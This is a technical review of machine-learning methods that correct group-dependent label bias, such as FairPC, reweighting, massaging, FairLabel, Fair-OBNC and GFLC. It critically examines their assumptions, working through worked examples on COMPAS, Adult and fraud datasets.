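At a 40% flip rate on COMPAS, ordinary confident learning did worse than predicting no rearrest for everyone, which would be wrong for about 45% of people in ProPublica's file. The failure seems to depend on which labels are flipped. When Zhang and colleagues flipped only the disadvantaged group's positive labels, also at a 40% rate, confident learning had an error rate of 32.1%, compared with 30.1% for their own method.

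These results are good evidence that the method can undo random flips added by researchers. They don't show that it can find hidden recidivists, because the original COMPAS labels served as the truth. The method also applies each group's model to the other group, so if the same record really predicts different outcomes in the two groups, the method can mistake that difference for label errors.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts the approach to images in which annotators have outlined objects. It compares groups by how often confident predictions contradict the annotations and by whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small. Here too, people can check the flagged cases by looking at them.

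### When flips depend on features

If the flip rates can vary with every feature, each combination of features has its own t, m and f, but the data supply only r. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that such flips cannot be identified from recorded labels without further assumptions. Li and colleagues leave to future work flips that depend on features other than the group.

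Estimators that don't account for this can fail to detect a large bias. Suppose police arrest 60% of reoffenders in heavily policed neighbourhoods and 30% elsewhere, regardless of group. If 80% of group 1's reoffenders live in heavily policed neighbourhoods but only 20% of group 2's do, the true m is 46% for group 1 and 64% for group 2. But if both groups include a few people in heavily policed neighbourhoods who are certain to reoffend, the highest r is 60% in each group. The anchor-point formula then gives an m of 40% for both, which wrongly implies that there is no label bias.

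Confident learning can make the data worse. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in a heavily policed neighbourhood and half of the 1,000 in a lightly policed one reoffend, with the same arrest rates as before. A model whose only feature is the neighbourhood predicts a 30% chance of arrest in the heavily policed one and 15% in the other. The method's thresholds would make everyone in the lightly policed neighbourhood a confident negative. It would remove the 150 people there whom police correctly arrested, and keep the 350 who reoffended without being arrested labelled as non-recidivists. A real model would have more features, but it would still learn to predict few arrests where police make few.

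On Adult, the method would tend to overlook small misreports near the cut-off. Someone who earns $51,000 usually resembles people who earn $49,000, so the model is rarely confident about either. It might catch a lawyer who earns $150,000 but is recorded at $45,000 because the Census Bureau filled in a missing answer. It would also wrongly flag a charity lawyer who really earns $45,000.

Several independent records of the same outcome would help. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and co-authors that three independent noisy labels for each case can identify feature-dependent flips, but two cannot. The following example shows why, for people with the same features and records that share the same flip rates:

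| | 50% reoffend, m = 40%, f = 0 | 20% reoffend, m = 10%, f = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One record is positive | 30% | 30% |
| Two records are both positive | 18% | 18% |
| Three records are all positive | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Two records cannot distinguish a group in which half reoffend from one in which a fifth do, but a third record can.

Errors in the records must be independent among people with the same features and true outcome. Errors in arrests, charges and convictions are not, because a person whom police never arrest is rarely charged or convicted. An arrest record, a confidential interview and a relative's account would come closer, although someone who hides a crime from the police may also hide it from the interviewer and the relative. For income, the records could be a survey answer, an employer's tax filing and bank deposits. If a waiter keeps his cash tips at home, the tax filing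 and the bank data would both understate his income, so their errors would not be independent.

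## How do latent-variable models infer the hidden label?

A latent-variable model treats the label people care about as a missing column in the dataset. For each person, it estimates the chance that this hidden label is positive, given their features, group and recorded label. The best-known models of this kind assume that positive hidden labels are equally common in every group, rather than requiring clean labels or known flip rates. The results depend heavily on that assumption, and whether it is reasonable depends on what the hidden label means. Researchers have used the hidden label to represent both the true label and the fair label, so it has its own symbol here, H.

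### Calders and Verwer's hidden label

In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer proposed treating the unbiased label as a hidden variable in *Three Naive Bayes Approaches for Discrimination-Free Classification*. The abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), describes labels influenced by gender or race discrimination. Calders and Verwer modified a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are unrelated among people with the same label, in three ways. The first changed the probability of a positive decision, the second trained a separate model for each group and balanced the two, and the third added the hidden variable.

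The hidden-variable version looks for people in the negative class who belong in the positive class, and vice versa, and swaps them. According to the 2023 survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, the separate models gave better results. In *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (2013), Verwer and Calders use the hidden variable to encode a belief about how discrimination affected past decisions, and they acknowledge in the abstract that all three methods can be seen as positive discrimination, so their hidden label was a fair label from the start.

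The naive Bayes assumption describes most datasets poorly. Adult has one column for marital status and another that identifies husbands and wives. Suppose being married triples the odds of a high income, and knowing that a married man is a husband adds nothing to the prediction. Naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice and multiply the odds by nine.

A poor description of the data can also make an unfair model look fair, as Choi and colleagues showed in 2021 with a small example. A model predicts a positive outcome with these probabilities:

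| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for people with a certain feature | 80% | 70% |
| Prediction for people without it | 30% | 40% |
| Share who have the feature | 70% | 40% |
| Average prediction | 65% | 52% |

The model violates demographic parity by 13 points. But an analyst who wrongly assumed that half of each group has the feature would calculate an average of 55% for both groups and conclude that the model was fair.

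### What FairPC assumes

FairPC, the model that Choi and colleagues built to avoid this problem, keeps the hidden label but drops the naive Bayes assumption. It breaks the probability of a person's data into four parts:

P(X, A, Y, H) = P(A) × P(H) × P(Y | H, A) × P(X | H, A).

The hidden label H has the same distribution, P(H), in every group A, so a prediction of H satisfies demographic parity. P(Y | H, A) gives the flip rates, the probabilities that the recorded label Y differs from H, which depend on the group but not on other features. P(X | H, A) can take any form, so the features X may be related to one another in any way.

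Without the restriction on flips, the model could fit any data using a hidden label unrelated to the features, and that label would be useless for prediction.

A simpler model achieves demographic parity by making the recorded label itself independent of the group. Choi and colleagues proved that FairPC can always fit the data at least as well, because it can reproduce that model by setting H equal to Y. If the recorded base rates differ between groups, FairPC fits strictly better, because it can model the difference as label flips.

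### From a recorded label to a probability

To test FairPC on data with known answers, Choi and colleagues generated artificial datasets from these rates:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 30% | 70% |
| Positive hidden label | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded as positive, if H is positive | 80% | 90% |
| Recorded as positive, if H is negative | 10% | 40% |

Out of 1,000 people in the minority, 500 have a positive hidden label. The data show 400 of them as positive and 100 as negative. Of the other 500, the data show 50 as positive and 450 as negative. A recorded negative therefore has a 100 in 550 chance of a positive hidden label, and a recorded positive has a 400 in 450 chance. The same calculation for the majority gives 50 in 350 and 450 in 650:

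| Chance that H is positive | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as negative | 18% | 14% |
| Recorded as positive | 89% | 69% |

The groups' label error rates differ most among recorded positives. Nearly a third of the majority's positive labels are wrong, compared with one in nine of the minority's.

These probabilities do not yet use the features. To include them, multiply the odds by how much more common a person's features are among hidden positives than among hidden negatives in the same group:

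odds that H is positive = odds from the recorded label × P(X | H=1, A) / P(X | H=0, A).

Suppose a person's features are 3 times as common among hidden positives as among hidden negatives. For a recorded negative in the minority, the odds of a positive hidden label rise from 100:450 to 300:450, a probability of 40%. In the majority, they rise from 50:300 to 150:300, or 33%. A positive hidden label would be more likely than not only if the features were more than 4.5 times as common among hidden positives in the minority, or 6 times in the majority. A recorded positive in the majority is easier to overturn, because its features need only be 2.25 times as common among hidden negatives as among hidden positives.

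### How the model learns the flip rates

In practice, an analyst does not know the rates in the first table. FairPC estimates them with expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure for fitting models with missing data. EM starts with a guess at the rates and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current rates to calculate each person's chance of a positive hidden label. The maximization step recalculates the rates, counting each person as partly positive and partly negative in proportion to those chances.

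For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have 450 and 650 recorded positives, and the model ignores their features. It starts with a hidden base rate of 50% and every flip rate at 10%.

1. Expectation: a recorded positive has a 90% chance of a positive hidden label, and a recorded negative has a 10% chance. The expected number of hidden positives is 450 × 0.9 + 550 × 0.1 = 460 in the first group and 620 in the second.
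2. Maximization: the shared base rate becomes (460 + 620) / 2,000 = 54%. In the first group, 55 of the 460 hidden positives have negative labels, so m rises to 12%, while f falls to 8%. In the second group, m falls to 6% and f rises to 17%.

After one round, the estimates imply that the data under-count positives in the first group and over-count them in the second. Because the hidden base rate must be the same for both groups, the recorded gap can only come from different flip rates.

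FairPC stores its probabilities in a probabilistic circuit, a network of simple calculations. Each input gives the probability of one variable's value, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The top of the circuit has four branches, one for each combination of group and hidden label. Each branch multiplies one part for the recorded label by another for the features, which keeps label flips independent of features. The circuit's structure alone does not make the hidden base rates equal across groups, so FairPC calculates the four branch weights from two numbers, the minority's share of the population and a single hidden base rate. In the artificial data, multiplying the group shares by the hidden base rate gives weights of 15%, 15%, 35% and 35%.

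A search algorithm called Strudel builds the rest of the circuit. It starts from a tree in which each feature depends directly on at most one other, then repeatedly splits the most heavily used connections to capture further relationships. The circuit can calculate exact probabilities in time proportional to its size, which many other flexible models cannot do.

EM updates the circuit's weights by counting how many people activate each connection. With no missing data, this count is the connection's flow. When H is missing, each person adds a fraction to the count, and the total is the expected flow. In the artificial data, before considering features, a minority member with a negative label adds 0.18 to the branch for hidden positives and 0.82 to the one for hidden negatives. The new weight of a connection is its expected flow divided by the total expected flow leaving the same sum node.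 One pass up the circuit and one pass down give all the expected flows for a person, even if some of their features are also missing.

### Why it starts from the recorded labels

EM improves the fit at every step, but where it ends up depends on where it starts. Swapping the meanings of "positive" and "negative" for H, and changing the rates to match, leaves the fit unchanged but reverses every prediction. Choi and colleagues therefore start from H = Y, reasoning that the hidden label should equal the recorded one if the data are already fair and should otherwise stay close to it. (Flip rates of exactly zero would never change, because EM would calculate zero flips in every round, so the starting values are presumably just above zero.)

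When training started with the hidden label H equal to the recorded label Y, the estimated rates ended very close to the actual ones. When it started from random values, some runs swapped the hidden label's positive and negative values in the majority group only. In those runs, almost all the majority members inferred to be negative had positive recorded labels, while the actual share among the majority's true negatives was 40%.

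A swap in one group is possible here because half of each group is positive, so swapping leaves the base rates equal. If 30% of each group were positive, swapping one group would raise its base rate to 70%, and the model requires equal base rates. The problem does not show up in the fit. With ten features, the average log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was −7.022 when EM started from H = Y and −7.024 when it started at random.

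Equal base rates also leave several sets of flip rates possible. If P(X | H, A) can take any form, the artificial records fit equally well if both hidden base rates are 45% and the only label errors are false positives for 36% of the majority's hidden negatives. FairPC probably avoided such alternatives partly because Choi and colleagues generated the features from simple trees, the same kind of structure Strudel starts from, but real features may not have that structure.

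### Results on artificial and real data

On the artificial datasets, which had 10 to 30 features, FairPC predicted the hidden label more accurately than Calders and Verwer's models. Its average accuracy was about 0.17 higher than that of FairLR, a logistic regression that limits the covariance between the group and the model's predictions. The artificial data satisfied all of the assumptions, so this is good evidence that modelling the flips helps when they hold.

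The real datasets were COMPAS, Adult and German. German is a credit-risk dataset with 1,000 rows. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap | Adult: accuracy | Gap | German: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPC | 88.1% | 0.9 | 82.2% | 2.8 | 64.7% | 5.6 |
| Naive Bayes with hidden label | 88.1% | 3.6 | 63.4% | 13.2 | 49.9% | 8.1 |
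| Circuit without hidden label | 87.7% | 2.4 | 83.1% | 8.4 | 68.0% | 5.0 |
| FairLR | 87.8% | 0.7 | 78.6% | 0.9 | 71.1% | 3.4 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 88.2% | 4.9 | 80.3% | 0.7 | 71.5% | 3.8 |

FairPC had the smallest gap of the probabilistic models on COMPAS and Adult, but FairLR had a smaller gap than FairPC on COMPAS, Adult and German. Choi and colleagues consider the German results too noisy for a significant conclusion, but their own tests show that FairLR was clearly more accurate than FairPC on that dataset.

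All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded labels, so they cannot show whether FairPC found the hidden ones. In the artificial data, the recorded label matches the hidden label for 85% of the minority and 75% of the majority. A model that predicted every hidden label correctly would therefore score only 78% against the records. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat agreement with the records as a sign that the hidden label is still a plausible basis for decisions.

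The label in the COMPAS experiment is probably a category of COMPAS score rather than rearrest. The dataset has 60,843 rows, more than three times the number of people whose scores ProPublica obtained, and 88% accuracy is far above the roughly 65% that models reach when they predict rearrest. If the label is a score category, the experiment provides little evidence about hidden recidivists, even though Choi and colleagues use rearrest to motivate their method.

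Under its assumptions, FairPC estimated from Adult that about 60% of women with a positive hidden label H have a negative recorded one. Nothing in the research on survey errors suggests that the Census Bureau missed most high-earning women. The figure makes sense only if H is a fair label and the model's purpose is to offset the pay gap.

### Do groups have equal base rates?

If H means actual reoffending, FairPC assumes that every group reoffends at the same rate. This may be a fair approximation for some offences. If confidential surveys found similar drug use in two groups with very different arrest rates, attributing the gap to policing would be more accurate than treating arrests as a measure of drug use. When the assumption is wrong, however, the model finds label bias that doesn't exist. For example, if 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 reoffend, and police arrest 60% of reoffenders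 in both, the recorded rates are 24% and 30%. With a shared base rate of 45% and no wrongful arrests, the model would estimate m, the share of reoffenders who are not arrested, as 47% in group 1 and 33% in group 2, although the true share is 40% in both.

The assumption that both groups have equal base rates is especially doubtful for people who already have an arrest. If police arrest members of group 1 more readily, people in that group can enter a recidivism dataset after committing fewer offences, as Grunwald's comparison of arrests and self-reports suggests. They might then reoffend less often than people in group 2, even if the two populations offend equally. Suppose 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group 1 and 48% in group 2. The recorded rate is 24% in both groups, so a model that assumes equal base rates can miss the bias entirely.

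If H is a fair label, the assumption is closer to a moral premise that groups would have equal outcomes without discrimination. That may be a sensible starting point for an employer who wants to keep past discrimination out of salary offers. The assumption is also explicit, so people who reject it can see what they disagree with.

But a moral premise about groups does not determine which individuals deserve a different label, so FairPC infers this from their features. It assumes that discrimination equally affects everyone in a group who has the same hidden label. If employers underpay mothers much more than other women, FairPC would give a positive label to too few mothers and too many other women, because it uses a single flip rate for all women with a positive hidden label.

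A fair label is also the wrong target for some decisions. A judge assessing danger to the public and a lender both need to know a person's actual risk, even if discrimination raised it.

*Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2020) adapts Calders and Verwer's model to predict labels from features without also modelling the features. It makes the choice of answer more explicit by calculating the flip rates that would give both groups a chosen base rate, instead of estimating those rates. On the Adult dataset, where 11% of women and 30% of men have positive labels, a target of 20.5% means treating 95 of every 1,000 women as wrongly negative and 95 of every 1,000 men as wrongly positive. The model then trains on the assumption that 95 of the 205 women with a positive target label, or 46%, have a negative recorded label. This reduces the penalty for predicting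 a high income for a woman whose recorded label is negative.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the resulting label distribution as auxiliary, with no meaning of its own. They also argue that a test set with unequal base rates is as defective as the training data, so they discard test cases until the rates are equal. On the balanced Adult data, their logistic regression raised women's rate of positive predictions from 52% to 93% of men's, while accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. Balancing the test set is consistent with their aim, but a balanced test set cannot measure how much the assumption harms predictions if base rates really differ.

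*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) uses a neural network to learn a hidden variable from biased labels. The paper argues that decisions based on this variable are fair, but the argument relies on an unbiased label that satisfies demographic parity.

### Using inferred labels to clean or weight data

In 2023, Anchlia and Choi, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, used FairPC's probabilities to repair datasets for other models. They tried three approaches:

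- Sampling draws a new label for each person at random, using that person's probability. If 100 people each have an 18% chance of a positive hidden label, about 18 of them get one.
- Thresholding gives a positive label to anyone whose probability is at least 50%. None of the 100 people would get one.
- Weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts each person as 0.18 of a positive and 0.82 of a negative when measuring a model's performance.

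If the probabilities are right, sampling gives unbiased estimates of a model's error rates. The corresponding weighted formula for the true positive rate in group a is

sum of p over the people in group a whom the model flags / (size of group a × P(H=1 | A=a)),

where p is each person's chance of a positive hidden label. Anchlia and Choi illustrate the idea with two groups of 100 people and a model that flags everyone with a certain feature. In group 1, the 35 flagged people with positive labels each have an 86% chance of a positive hidden label, which makes 30 hidden positives. Another 20 people have positive labels but no flag, and their chance is 50%, which adds 10. The true positive rate is therefore 30 in 40, or 75%. It is also 75% in group 2, whereas the recorded labels give 64% and 50%.

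Anchlia and Choi describe this model as satisfying equalized odds, but its false positive rates on the hidden label are 67% and 17% for the two groups, so it satisfies only equal opportunity. FairPC also could not have produced the probabilities in the example. In group 1, among those whose hidden label is negative, 5 of the 40 with the feature have a positive recorded label, compared with 10 of the 20 without it. The chance of a label being flipped therefore depends on the feature, which FairPC does not allow.

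Their tests on artificial data were more successful. With ten features, they measured the difference between groups in true positive rates for several models:

| Model | Gap on hidden labels | On recorded labels | With sampled labels | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on hidden labels | 19.7 points | 4.1 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Logistic regression trained on recorded labels | 49.4 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
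| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 5.2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

An audit based on recorded labels would have missed most of the first model's gap. Cleaning the labels also improved training. Logistic regression was 60.6% accurate on the hidden labels when trained on the recorded ones, 72.0% when trained on thresholded labels, and 72.1% when trained on the hidden labels. Training on thresholded labels instead of recorded ones reduced its violation of equalized odds from 51 points to 23, close to the 21 points it had when trained on hidden labels.

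FairPC inferred 90% to 94% of the hidden labels correctly in these datasets. If the flip rates were the same as in the 2021 experiment, the recorded labels would have been right 78% of the time, so the method would have corrected more than half of the errors.

On real data, the thresholded labels matched 98% of the recorded labels in COMPAS and 97% in Adult. Anchlia and Choi conclude that other fairness methods can confidently use the thresholded labels. But matching recorded labels that may be biased is weak evidence of accuracy, since leaving every label unchanged would give a 100% match.

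Thresholding also does not equalize base rates in Adult. Women make up about a third of the dataset, and the method changed 2.7% of its labels. Even if every change had given a woman a positive label, fewer than 20% of women would have one, compared with 30% of men. FairPC can raise the estimated chance of a positive hidden label for many women without lifting many of those chances above the 50% threshold. An analyst who accepts the equal-base-rate assumption should therefore prefer sampling or weighting.

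Sampling and weighting should give similar results if the model is right. But for a logistic regression trained on Adult's recorded labels, the estimated gap in true positive rates was 39 points with sampling and 46 with weighting, compared with 25 using the recorded labels. The difference between sampling and weighting suggests that FairPC describes Adult imperfectly, and without clean labels nobody can tell which of the three estimates is closest to the true gap.

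*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes mitigation as an unmet need when both the true labels and the bias are unknown. FairPC can run in that situation, but only by making an assumption about base rates. Anchlia and Choi point out that an analyst with outside estimates of the flip rates could hold those rates constant in the model and learn everything else from the data.

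Survey data could conflict with the assumption that both groups have the same true reoffending rate. If the recorded rearrest rates are 24% and 30%, and surveys show that police miss 40% of reoffenders in both groups and arrest nobody by mistake, the true rates must be 40% and 50%. FairPC requires equal hidden base rates, so it cannot match those records given these error rates. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a newer system for modelling bias, makes that requirement optional.

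## How do other methods reweight, relabel or adjust training?

An analyst can count some records more than others, change labels that look wrong, or change the penalty for predictions that disagree with the recorded labels, rather than infer a hidden label for each person. Reweighting and relabeling usually aim for equal rates across groups, so they can close a gap without making the labels more accurate. Adjusting the penalty is meant to fit the model to the true labels, but it requires the flip rates or close approximations. In tests on COMPAS and Adult, researchers either scored these methods against the recorded labels or treated those labels as the truth and flipped some of them artificially.

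### Reweighting records

Besides assuming that the original labels were fair, Jiang and Nachum assume that the biased process stayed as close to them as it could while producing a certain disparity. Write p for a person's chance of a positive label before the bias and r for the recorded chance. The distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

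r log(r/p) + (1−r) log((1−r)/(1−p)).

Suppose the bias lowers one group's positive rate by a fixed amount. The smallest total change is the one that minimises this distance plus λr for each member of the group, where λ is a single number large enough to produce the disparity. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

log(r/(1−r)) = log(p/(1−p)) − λ, or p/(1−p) = e^λ × r/(1−r).

The bias therefore divides the odds of everyone in the group by the same factor, and multiplying by that factor restores the true odds. If the factor is 2, a recorded chance of 20% becomes 33%, 50% becomes 67%, and 80% becomes 89%.

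An analyst can get the same effect by weighting the training data. Each recorded positive in the group gets a weight of e^λ/(1+e^λ), and each recorded negative gets 1/(1+e^λ). If e^λ is 2, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Among 100 people with a recorded chance of 20%, the 20 positives then count as 13.3 and the 80 negatives as 26.7, so a model trained on the weighted data learns a chance of 33%.

Since λ is unknown, the method searches for it:

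1. Train a model with equal weights and set each group's λ to zero.
2. Subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from each group's rate.
3. Subtract that difference from the group's λ.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and return to step 2.

If the model gives positive predictions to 20% of a group and 30% of everyone, the group's λ rises to 0.1 and the weight on its positive labels rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds. For equal opportunity, the second step compares true positive rates, but it has to calculate them from the recorded labels, which the method assumes are biased.

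The tests used logistic regression on both datasets, with groups defined by race and sex. The violation in the table is how much groups' rates differ from the overall rate.

| Dataset and criterion | Error before | Violation before | Error after | Violation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 31.5% | 20.5 points | 35.4% | 1.6 points |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 31.5% | 23.7 | 33.6% | 7.7 |
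| COMPAS, equalized odds | 31.5% | 23.7 | 35.1% | 6.6 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 14.2% | 11.7 | 16.5% | 0.4 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 14.2% | 12.0 | 14.5% | 0.9 |
| Adult, equalized odds | 14.2% | 12.0 | 14.6% | 2.2 |

Reweighting did not always perform best. Giving each group its own cut-off on COMPAS left an equal opportunity violation of only 2.6 points, with an error of 31.6%. When the model could not use group membership as a feature, enforcing demographic parity on COMPAS raised the error to 42.6%.

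Like FairPC's results on real data, these figures are based on the recorded labels, so they show a smaller disparity in the records but not whether the method recovered the true outcomes.

The paper tests its method against true labels only once, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and set the method to predict a 2 for one image in ten, the correct rate. The corrected model was 97.0% accurate, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% when trained on the true labels. These label changes don't fit the paper's own assumption, because a clear image of a 7 has almost no chance of being a 2, and multiplying odds that close to zero by a moderate factor cannot produce the 20% chance in the altered data. The method probably worked because most images of every digit kept the right label and the correct rate of 2s was known,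 but neither condition holds for reoffending.

### When the reweighting assumption fails

Like FairPC, reweighting that aims for demographic parity treats a true difference in reoffending rates as bias. It also does not correct errors that affect every group equally. If true rates are equal and police miss half of the reoffenders in every group, the recorded rates are also equal, so the weights never change.

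Even when reweighting restores a group's true base rate, it can get individual risks wrong. Suppose half of a group has a true risk of 20% and half has a true risk of 80%, and police arrest half of the reoffenders. The recorded risks are then 10% and 40%. Recovering the true risks requires multiplying the odds by 2.25 for the safer half and by 6 for the riskier half, but reweighting allows only one factor per group. The factor that restores the group's average to 50% is about 3.7, which overestimates the safer half's risk at 29% and underestimates the riskier half's at 71%.

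This happens because group-dependent label flips make the recorded probability a linear function of the true one, while Jiang and Nachum's bias multiplies the odds. Under their assumption, a person who is certain to reoffend is also certain to have an arrest on file.

Jiang and Nachum's main guarantee also requires a flexible model. Weights change how much each kind of person counts in training. With a factor of 2, people with a recorded chance of 80% count one and a half times as much as people with a recorded chance of 20%. A model that can take almost any smooth shape fits both groups, but a logistic regression, which they used on COMPAS and Adult, may fit one group better only by fitting the other worse. The guarantee is also weak when there are many features, because the error bound in their proof shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number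 of features. With 10 features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data.

### Massaging: changing labels to close a gap

Jiang and Nachum prefer weights partly because changing labels might legally count as training on falsified data. The best-known method that does change labels is massaging, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2009. It trains a model to rank people, then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive and an equal number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group as negative. The total number of positives therefore stays the same.

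Take five people from an income dataset:

| Person | Model's score | Recorded label | Label after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.9 | High income | High income |
| Man 2 | 0.6 | High income | Low income |
| Man 3 | 0.3 | Low income | Low income |
| Woman 1 | 0.7 | Low income | High income |
| Woman 2 | 0.2 | Low income | Low income |

The gap is 67 percentage points, because two of the three men have a positive label and neither of the two women does. One swap lowers the men's rate by 33 points and raises the women's by 50, so closing the gap takes 67/83, or about 0.8, swaps, which rounds to one. The rates are then 33% for men and 50% for women, which is as close as swaps can bring them.

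The size of the gap determines how many labels change, and the ranking determines whose. Neither step uses evidence that a label is wrong. Man 2 may really have a high income, and his score of 0.6 isn't evidence against that. In Adult, where women are about a third of the data, equalizing rates of 11% and 30% would require changing about 42 labels in each direction for every 1,000 people.

### FairLabel: asking how the other group would fare

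*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham) trains a model only on the favoured group and applies it to the disadvantaged group. If the model predicts a positive label for someone whose recorded label is negative, the method changes the label. An optional second stage trains a model on the disadvantaged group and removes positive labels in the favoured group where that model predicts negative ones. The analyst can set the cut-offs so that both groups have similar rates.

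On Adult, a positive label for a woman would mean that a man with her record would probably have a high income, which makes it a fair label. The comparison is sometimes strained for women recorded as wives, because a model trained only on men is trained on almost no examples with that value.

Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on artificial datasets of 100,000 cases where they knew which labels they had changed. With a bias rate of 20%, it corrected 86.7% of the altered labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups together. It also made more wrong changes, at a rate of 20.0% against 11.5%. If that rate is a share of true negatives, FairLabel could add more errors than it removes. In a group with 500 true negatives and 500 true positives, 100 of them recorded as negative, it would correct 87 of the 100 errors but create 100 new ones. Sengamedu and Pham nevertheless report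 a better F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, for FairLabel (0.88 against 0.78). The true labels in these datasets did not depend on the group, so a model trained on one group would also work for the other.

On real data, FairLabel reports only the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.67 on Adult and from 0.62 to 1.16 on COMPAS, where the method overshot parity and favoured Black defendants. These results show that the disparity changed, but not that the method recovered the true labels. Because the COMPAS ratio starts below 1, the favourable label is probably the absence of a rearrest. In that case, FairLabel relabels some rearrested Black defendants as not having reoffended. This could correct labels that came from wrongful arrests, but it could not identify people who reoffended without being rearrested.

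### Fair-OBNC: changing the least plausible labels

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) checks each label for evidence of error before changing it. It adapts ordering-based noise correction (OBNC), which trains many models and changes the labels that most of them vote against, starting with the strongest disagreement. If 90 of 100 models vote against a recorded label, its margin, which measures this disagreement, is (2 × 10 − 100)/100 = −0.8.

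Fair-OBNC also requires each label change to reduce the gap between groups. With an overall positive rate of 20% and a tolerance of 5%, each group's rate must fall between 19% and 21%. A group of 1,000 with a rate of 24% needs 30 fewer positives, and one with a rate of 16% needs 30 more. The method goes down the ordered list making only those changes, and stops when it reaches the target, a limit on the number of changes or a minimum level of disagreement. The models can exclude the group and any features closely related to it.

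The test used a dataset of bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, rather than COMPAS or Adult. Roughly half the applicants were aged 50 or over. The researchers shuffled the age column so that both age groups had the same true fraud rate, then flipped labels only in the older group. The next table shows the share of labels that matched the originals after the researchers had flipped legitimate applications to fraudulent. The "no correction" column follows from the group sizes and the flip rates.

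| Share of older group's legitimate labels flipped | No correction | OBNC | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | about 95% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 20% | about 90% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |

OBNC did far worse than doing nothing because it changed about 27% of all labels on average. Massaging gained nothing because it shifted errors from older applicants to younger ones. At the 20% flip rate, about 198 of every 1,000 older applicants were legitimate but labeled as fraud. Massaging removed about half of these false labels but added about as many in the younger group, whose labels had all been correct, so the two groups ended up equally mislabeled. Fair-OBNC left about 112 false fraud labels per 1,000 older applicants and created 38 per 1,000 younger ones. It also relabeled 24% of the older group's real frauds as legitimate.

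Flips in the other direction matter more for recidivism, because a fraud recorded as legitimate resembles a recidivist recorded as not reoffending. When the researchers relabeled 20% of the older group's frauds as legitimate, 19.4% were still mislabeled after Fair-OBNC. The method also labeled 6.4% of the younger group's real frauds as legitimate, so the two groups' rates moved closer together only because frauds were hidden in both.

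Training models on Fair-OBNC's labels instead of the flipped ones improved demographic parity by 150% on average, though the models caught slightly fewer frauds. A simpler method, which resamples the data until both groups have the same fraud rate, did about as well. Massaging had the opposite effect from the one intended. Each model flagged the applicants with the top 1% of scores, and after massaging, all of them were younger applicants.

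An earlier comparison, *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), found that OBNC restored more of the original labels than the other methods tested. But when the researchers scored the resulting models on test labels that were also biased, OBNC did about as well as no correction. An analyst who has only biased test labels could therefore overlook a useful correction.

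### GFLC: comparing people with their neighbours

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, use the same fraud data and decide how many labels to change in the same way as Fair-OBNC, but they rank the candidates differently. Each person's score is

0.2 × model uncertainty + 0.6 × disagreement with neighbours + 0.2 × gain in demographic parity.

The neighbours are the 10 people with the most similar features, and closer neighbours count more. Before comparing labels, the method uses a geometric measure of curvature to strengthen links within tight clusters and weaken links between them. The uncertainty term favours people about whom the model is unsure, whereas Fair-OBNC's margin does the opposite and favours labels that many models reject.

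Disagreement with neighbours is doubtful evidence that a label is wrong when positives are rare. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, most real frauds probably have only legitimate neighbours, so correct fraud labels would look wrong.

GFLC was better than Fair-OBNC at ranking frauds above legitimate applications. With 5% of the older group's labels flipped, it correctly ranked a random pair of one fraud and one legitimate application 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% for Fair-OBNC. With 20% flipped, the figures were 79.9% and 75.2%. GFLC also stayed close to demographic parity at every cut-off, while Fair-OBNC moved far from it at high cut-offs. Some of GFLC's advantage may come from the choice of settings, because the comparison is between one chosen configuration of GFLC and the average of 50 random configurations of Fair-OBNC. Sulaiman and Roy flipped labels only in the training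 data and tested the models against the original labels. As in the Fair-OBNC study, shuffling ages made the true fraud rates equal across age groups, which favours any method that aims for equal rates.

### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

A model learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. If an analyst knows each group's flip rates, they can change the loss so that its average on recorded labels equals the ordinary loss on true labels. Natarajan and co-authors developed this idea in 2013, and Wang and colleagues apply it to flip rates that differ by group.

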